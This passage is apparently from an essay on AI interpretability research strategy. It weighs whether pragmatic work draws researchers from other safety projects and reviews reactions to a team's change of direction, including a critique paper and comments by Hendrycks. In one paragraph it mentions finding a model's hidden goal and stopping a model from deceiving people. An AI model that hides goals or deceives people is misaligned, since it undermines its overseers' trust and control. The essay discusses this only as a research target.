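The claim that interpretability and control can take in researchers at no cost to other work applies only when those researchers join the field. Once they work in safety, each year they spend on a weaker project gives up what their best available project would have produced. A hypothetical team of ten that learned little in six months would use up five researcher-years, even if all ten had come from finance.

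The team's belief that curiosity-driven work is oversupplied is an impression. In a footnote, the team admits that it is hard to judge how over- or undersupplied the scientific mindset is, but adds that safety researchers who like empirical science seem historically to have been drawn to mechanistic interpretability. This counts against the no-cost claim, because these people were already interested in safety and might have done other safety work.

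The team was less sure whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, saying it was "pretty hard to tell". Reverse-engineering is a narrower activity than curiosity-driven science. The team once pursued it and often discussed it, but finds it harder to say how much of it people do in practice. A funder who wanted to move people out of ambitious reverse-engineering would first have to find out how many people are doing it.

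### How others responded

Ambitious research continued after the announcement. David Bau, whose group wrote an influential early paper on editing a model's factual knowledge, replied with *In Defense of Curiosity*, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared four days after the announcement. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had explained almost a year earlier why they had moved away from mechanistic work. Another thought that newcomers to alignment and interpretability should consider activism and policy first, to gain more time for research.

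Work on sparse autoencoders continued too. Later that month, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its collection for Gemma 2. Much of the work behind it must have predated the announcement, so the release doesn't contradict the change of direction, but it does show that a team can lower a project's priority without moving everyone off it. Nanda also kept taking in newcomers, having opened applications for his summer 2026 fellows a week before the announcement.

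*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that pragmatic interpretability may waste the effort of the researchers who do it. The paper describes two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a measured result. Work with a model's internals has high overheads, and on the second scoreboard it competes with simple methods that don't have them. Researchers then drop whatever fails to beat those methods, including work that was teaching them something. The paper advises researchers to "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric."

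If that's right, interpretability researchers who become pragmatic give up their special advantage and compete with ordinary engineers, who may be better at the work. The objection is strongest for tasks like detecting harmful prompts, where anyone can train a classifier, and much weaker for tasks that test understanding. A researcher who finds a model's hidden goal, or predicts which change to a prompt will stop it deceiving people, makes progress on both a practical task and understanding the model. Nanda's team also tells people to check that a project suits interpretability's strengths, and to consider doing something else if it doesn't.

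Jack Lindsey's five-person interpretability team at Anthropic, which did the steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, offers another reason to doubt that the two aims must conflict. The team mostly follows its curiosity and uses a practical task as a final check. DeepMind's team considers it unusually successful but doesn't think most researchers could work with so little structure. The critique's author could fairly reply that the success of five exceptional people is a poor guide to how the next fifty researchers will do.

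Hendrycks, a longstanding critic of mechanistic interpretability, blamed prestige for the approach's years of dominance. Commenting on the announcement, he thanked Nanda for changing course publicly, since most people do so quietly. But he thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable, and said the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture", with Olah as his example. He had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved safety problems.

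He gave no evidence that prestige mattered more than good tutorials or quick feedback, and any of these could explain the field's dominance. Even if he's right, the effect on other alignment work depends on whom the prestige attracted. Olah's reputation brought new people into safety if his papers drew in physicists and computer vision researchers who would never have considered it, but it took researchers from other work if the papers mainly influenced people who were already choosing between safety projects. Prestige may also affect who follows the pragmatic approach, because Nanda is one of the best-known people in the field and has trained dozens of its newer members. Some of them will probably change direction because he did, whether or not the new work suits them.
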